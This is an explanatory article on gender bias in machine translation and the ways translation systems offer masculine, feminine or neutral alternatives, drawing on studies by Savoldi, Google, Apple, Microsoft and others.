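In practice the probabilities would be slightly unequal and would vary with the rest of the sentence. Suppose the masculine averages 51% across many sentences about doctors, and the probabilities follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the masculine would be more probable in 69% of the sentences. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would be more probable in 98%, so a model that is nearly balanced on average can still produce the masculine almost every time.

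Balancing the examples by discarding some can also reverse the default. If the developer discards masculine examples at random until 15 of each gender remain, "El" and "La" each start at 50%, but the nouns after them keep their old proportions. "El doctor" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, because the other 40% of masculine examples use "médico". "La doctora" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the rest of the sentence is equally probable in both versions, beam search will translate every doctor as a woman. Adding gender-swapped copies avoids this because each masculine wording gets a feminine counterpart.

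Rebalancing can change which gender the system guesses and make its guesses more even across many sentences. But a single translation still can't show that the other version was just as valid.

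## How can a system offer both forms?

A woman who translates her biography into Italian with a system that defaults to the masculine has to correct the result before she can use it, while a man often has nothing to correct. A system that offered both forms would let either of them pick the right one, but it would have to recognise when a second version is needed and produce it.

### What a single output costs the user

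In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra work the feminine version takes. They asked 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Six groups of participants each corrected 250 sentences twice, once so that the translation referred to a woman and once so that it referred to a man. No participant saw the same sentence in both versions or knew the purpose of the study.

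| Editors and target language | Gender in the English | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian | Stated | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Professionals, Italian | Open (speaker) | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Professionals, Italian | Open (biography) | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
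| Professionals, Spanish | Open (biography) | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German | Open (biography) | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Students, Italian | Open (biography) | 2 h 08 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed about three times as many edits per word. The gap was smallest when the English stated the gender. It was larger for the students than for the professionals who worked on the same Italian biographies, because the students changed little except the gendered words. The students' figures are therefore probably the closest measure of the extra work caused by gender errors alone.

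Whether translators are paid for the extra editing time depends on how the work is priced. Under one common scheme, a customer pays 35% of the normal translation rate if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words and 40% if it needs 10 to 20. The Italian texts that the professionals edited averaged 4.6 edits per 100 words for the masculine and 10.9 for the feminine, so the feminine version would cost €202.63 instead of €177.30. The feminine average is barely over the threshold, so a slightly better system would make the prices equal even though the feminine version would still need more editing. Under a flat rate per word, the prices would also be equal, and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

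Every sentence in the study needed at least one gendered word for a person, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary text. Automatic scores were a poor guide to the effort, with a correlation of only −0.19 between the gender gap in BLEU and the gap in edits. Savoldi and colleagues did not test a system that displays both forms, so they measured only the work such a system might save.

### Turning the missing gender into an input

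A conventional model can't tell from "The doctor is tired" whether to write "el" or "la". Developers can supply the missing information as a label. Before training, software checks whether each Spanish translation is masculine or feminine and adds a matching marker to the English sentence. The model then estimates the probability of each word given the source, the earlier words and the label g:

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x, g)

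In the example with 85 masculine translations and 15 feminine ones, the masculine marker now always leads to "el" and the feminine marker to "la". The loss is lowest when the model gives "el" a probability of 1 after the masculine marker and 0 after the feminine one. The average loss on that word can fall from 0.42 nats to zero, and the 85 to 15 split no longer determines the output. The model still has fewer feminine examples to learn from.

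Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested an early version of this idea on their Europarl data. They labelled the English source with the speaker's gender, so a speech by a woman began with the word "FEMALE". With the labels, BLEU for English into French rose from 37.8 to 39.3. It rose from 37.3 to 38.6 on sentences in which women used the first person singular, and from 39.0 to 39.7 on the equivalent sentences by men. The labelled system correctly wrote "heureuse" for a happy woman where the unlabelled one wrote "heureux", but both used a masculine form for an embarrassed woman. Scores for Spanish, German, Dutch and Swedish fell slightly, and Finnish fell by a statistically significant 0.5 points.

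Many of the French improvements came from word choice rather than gender agreement. For example, the labelled system wrote "plusieurs remarques" ("several remarks") where the other wrote "un nombre de commentaires" ("a number of comments"). Men and women in the European Parliament differ somewhat in vocabulary, and the system had learned some of that difference from the labels. This improves BLEU, but it is a problem for a product that has to show two translations differing only in gender.

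A user can get a similar effect without retraining the model. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes starting the text with a short phrase that reveals the speaker's gender, such as "she said:". With Google Translate, this raised BLEU on the same French test sets from 39.0 to 40.0 for women and from 39.3 to 40.0 for men.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020) labelled the gender of individual words. A label for the speaker wouldn't help with a sentence about somebody else, and one label per sentence couldn't describe both a female doctor and a male nurse. Their software found the grammatical gender of each word in the translation and copied it to the matching English word. In an English–Latvian pair, "secretary" would get a feminine label if the translator wrote "sekretāre"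 and a masculine one for "sekretārs". They also trained the system on a copy of the data without the labels, so it could still translate when nobody supplied any.

A new sentence has no translation to copy gender labels from. For the WinoMT test, the researchers used AllenNLP to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and labelled that person with the pronoun's gender. The last column shows the accuracy when they supplied the correct labels themselves.

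| Target language | No labels | Labels from AllenNLP | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| French | 48.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% |
| Russian | 32.3% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| Lithuanian | 38.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |

In German, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 14.4 points to 1.7 with correct labels, but only to 11.1 with AllenNLP's. In French, it fell from 11.8 points to 2.8 with correct labels and 10.1 with AllenNLP's. Most of the remaining stereotyping in these two languages therefore seems to come from AllenNLP, the program that assigns the labels. In Latvian, the gap did not shrink even with correct labels.

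When a sentence leaves the gender open, no single label is correct, and the system defaults to the gender it usually produces. A developer can get both forms by running the sentence twice, once with each gender label.

### Two translations and a check

Google's 2018 feature for Turkish worked this way. Johnson describes three steps:

1. A classifier judges whether the Turkish leaves a person's gender open.
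2. The translation model produces one version with a masculine label and one with a feminine label.
3. A check compares the two versions, and the user sees both only if they pass.

The classifier couldn't rely on finding the pronoun "o", because Turkish often omits it. "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as gender-neutral or not.

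For the second step, Google divided its parallel text into pairs with feminine words, pairs with masculine words and pairs with neither. The check then required one version to be feminine, the other to be masculine, and everything else to be identical. "She is a doctor" and "he is a physician" would fail, so the user would get the single default translation.

This last requirement caused many failures. The model learned feminine and masculine output from different texts and produced each version separately, so the wording often differed between the two. If a sentence had five places where the wording could vary, and the two versions agreed at each of them 90% of the time, they would match completely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). When Google extended the method to more languages, the system missed up to 40% of the queries that should have received two translations. Each source language also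 needed its own classifier and rated examples.

### Rewriting the first translation

In 2020 Google replaced the Turkish system with one that translates once and then edits the result. If a gender-neutral source sentence gets a gendered English translation, a second model rewrites the English with the other gender. The second model starts from the finished sentence, so it is unlikely to make unrelated changes such as "doctor" to "physician". A final check still confirms that the two translations differ only in gender.

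The rewriter needed millions of pairs of English sentences that differ only in gender, and Google generated them from ordinary English text. Software swapped the pronouns and listed the possible results. For example, "he lost his keys" could become "she lost her keys" or "she lost hers keys", and a language model picked the more plausible one. The rewriter learned from these pairs to change gender in both directions and, according to Johnson, produced the requested gender 99% of the time. It had to learn little more than pronouns, so the method suits translation into English better than translation into Spanish.

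Google measured the improvement as bias reduction. If b is the share of cases in which a system makes a gender choice that the source leaves open, then

bias reduction = (b before − b after) / b before

For Turkish, the 2018 system reduced unsupported gender choices by 60%, and the rewriter reduced them by 95%. If the original single-output system had made an unsupported choice in 90% of cases, the rate would have dropped to 36% in 2018 and to 4.5% with the rewriter. The 90% is only an illustration, since Google published only the relative figures. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, the reduction was at least 90%. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

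Despite these figures, the model could still have favoured the male form for doctors. Its first translation could be "he is a doctor" every time, with the rewriter adding "she is a doctor" afterwards. If the rewriter or the final check fails, the user gets the same stereotyped translation as before.

Microsoft uses rewriting for the harder direction, from English into languages with grammatical gender. *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes a program that first identifies the people whose gender the English sentence doesn't specify. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", the lawyer is a woman and only the driver's gender is unknown. The system then generates several rewrites of the translation, discards those that break grammatical agreement, and scores the rest with the translation model, because the best rewrite should also be a good translation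 of the English.

### A separate choice for each person

Two versions are too few when a sentence leaves open the gender of more than one person. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, but a system that offers only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version leaves out the two in which the secretary and the boss differ in gender. If the genders of k people can vary independently, there are 2ᵏ combinations, or 16 for four people.

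Several nouns in a sentence can refer to the same person, and the sentence may already show some people's genders. Apple's researchers give the example of a lawyer who fought to keep "his child, who is a gangster" safe from a judge. The sentence has four nouns for people but only three people, because the child is the gangster. "His" shows that the lawyer is a man, but the genders of the child and the judge are unknown, which leaves four possible combinations.

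*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, the Apple study, proposes a way to produce all the combinations in one translation. The model writes both forms wherever the gender matters:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

If the system chose the gender at each of the three places independently, it could produce eight sentences, but four of them would be ungrammatical, such as one with "el secretario" and "enojada". The system therefore has to record that the first two places depend on the secretary and the third on the boss. If the user makes the secretary a woman, both words for the secretary change and the word for the boss stays the same.

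During training, special markers show where each pair of forms begins, where the masculine form ends and where the pair closes. The model learns to write the markers along with the words. To learn which person each pair belongs to, it receives an additional penalty:

L′ = L − (λ/s) Σ log P(aᵢ)

L is the usual training loss, s is the number of pairs in the translation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P(aᵢ) is the weight that one chosen attention head gives to the correct English noun when the model writes the marker between the two forms. The penalty is small when the head gives "secretary" a high weight as the model writes the marker in "enojado / enojada".

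Ordinary parallel text has only one gendered form in each place, so the researchers had to add the other. Their software identified the people whose gender was unspecified, made an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the human translation, merged the two, and linked each difference to a person. In conventional training, "el" and "la" are alternatives that split the probability, so the most probable output leaves out the less common form. When a model trains on the merged translations, both forms are part of the correct answer, so a search for the single most probable output can return them together.

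The researchers trained one model on ordinary parallel text and another on the expanded text. They measured bias as the difference in BLEU between the masculine and feminine versions of the output, each scored against a reference of the same gender. The last two columns show how often the second model offered alternatives when it should have, and how often it was right when it did.

| Target language | BLEU gap, ordinary model | BLEU gap, model with alternatives | Needed alternatives offered | Offers that were right |
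|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.6 | 0.8 | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Spanish | 10.4 | 1.0 | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| French | 8.1 | 0.8 | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| Portuguese | 12.5 | 1.1 | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Russian | 5.3 | 1.5 | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| Italian | 11.6 | 3.2 | 89.4% | 93.7% |

The Italian result is notable because the automatically generated examples used to train the expansion software included no Italian translations. Translation quality on FLORES stayed the same for German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points for the other languages. The model linked a pair of forms to the correct person at least 91% of the time.

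The pairs themselves were less reliable. Only 38% to 62% of those the model wrote matched a pair in the reference. Some of the mismatches must be harmless, since a model that writes "médico / médica" where the reference has "doctor / doctora" gets no credit. When the software started from a human translation, which fixed the wording, 79% to 88% of its pairs matched.

Developers also have to balance missed alternatives against wrong ones. The study compares Apple's software with an older rewriter that was tested on GATE, Microsoft's collection of ambiguous sentences. When changing masculine Spanish translations to feminine, the older rewriter had a precision of 95% and a recall of 40%, so its changes were nearly always right but it missed most of the sentences it should have changed. Apple's software had a precision of 90% and a recall of 69%.

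### When neither form fits

A masculine and a feminine version still leave out people who are neither men nor women. They can also be more specific than the user wants. Someone writing a job advertisement may not want to choose a gender, and a neutral translation would leave it unspecified, as the original does.

Gender-neutral wording is easier in some target languages than in others. A system translating from Turkish into English can write "they are a doctor" instead of "he is a doctor", which changes only the pronoun and verb. In the Spanish sentence "el doctor está cansado" ("the doctor is tired"), three of the four words are masculine and would have to change. A translator can write "el personal médico" ("the medical staff"), whose grammatical gender is fixed, but this turns one doctor into a group. "I am tired" can become "siento cansancio" ("I feel tiredness"), which avoids the adjective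 but sounds more formal. A long text about one person may need such a workaround in nearly every sentence.

Avoiding gender can also be the wrong choice. If the original says someone is non-binary, a translation with no gendered words leaves that out. In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem distinguish such indirect wording from direct non-binary language, which uses pronouns that make the identity visible. They studied the Dutch subtitles for Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*, whom the English dialogue calls "they". The human subtitlers used a direct form such as "die" or "hen" in 29 of 36 places and an indirect one in the other 7. ModernMT, a translation system, used the plural "ze" in 26 of the 36, which wrongly refers to Cal as more than one person.

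The researchers then showed 77 people a 90-second clip with one of three sets of subtitles. Viewers found the machine's pronouns the least suitable for Cal. Most participants were under 36, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so the result may not hold for Dutch speakers in general. But the system's error is clear without a survey, and offering a choice between "he" and "she" wouldn't fix it.

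Apple's method could in principle include a neutral form in each place. For k people, the number of combinations would rise from 2ᵏ to 3ᵏ (from 16 to 81 for four people), but the model would have to write only one more form per place. Deciding what the neutral form should be is harder. Dutch has several competing pronouns, and speakers disagree about which sound natural. Savoldi and colleagues left neutral and non-binary forms out of their editing study for a related reason, since participants' familiarity with them would have affected how long the editing took.

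### What the services offer in 2026

The four best-known services all let some users choose a gender, but for few languages.

| Service | What the user gets | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | A feminine and a masculine version | Sentences from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and from English into Spanish; single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish |
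| Bing Translator (Microsoft) | A feminine and a masculine version | English into Spanish, French and Italian |
| Apple Translate | A choice for each person | English into Spanish, French and Portuguese |
| DeepL Translator | A question about the person's gender | Between English and German |

The languages listed for Google come from its 2018 and 2020 announcements. Google's current help page says only that the feature covers single words in "several languages" and short phrases and sentences in fewer. In English, the feminine version appears first because the labels are in alphabetical order. When a user saves one version, Google saves both.

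In February 2026 Google began adding another kind of alternative translation, based on Gemini. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, presents it as a way to find the right tone or idiom and get advice on when to use each expression. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* reports that it started in the app in the United States and India. An interface like this could also tell users when the source text doesn't specify a doctor's gender, but Google didn't announce it for that purpose.

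In March 2023, Microsoft announced the languages for which Bing offers both forms, and that announcement was still at the top of the gender posts on its translator blog in September 2026. Developers who use Azure can also set a gender for translations by a language model.

Apple introduced its feature with iOS 17. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* confirms that the feature uses the method from the company's research, and lists neutral forms and non-binary identities as topics for future work. MacStories' *Is Apple’s Translate App Still Getting Lost in Translation?* describes how the app highlights gendered words, which the user can tap to change. The translation still has to start with one form, so a user who doesn't tap gets that default.

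DeepL's Clarify feature asks the user about gender, idioms and words with several meanings instead of showing alternatives. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported its launch in March 2025. DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* says the feature is for paying subscribers, and DeepL's *Clarify* page still listed only English and German in May 2026.

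A question can be clearer than a label for someone who doesn't read the target language. Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* points out that "feminine" beside a translation of "How do you like your new doctor?" could refer to the doctor, the person addressed or the speaker. Fairslator, a tool that rewrites the output of other translation systems, shows the user a question instead: "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?" Its developer, Michal Měchura, found that Google usually offered two versions only for simple sentences like "I am a doctor". Měchura has an interest in the comparison and says a proper evaluation has yet to be done. But Google's own help page limits the feature to short texts, so it would rarely cover a biography.
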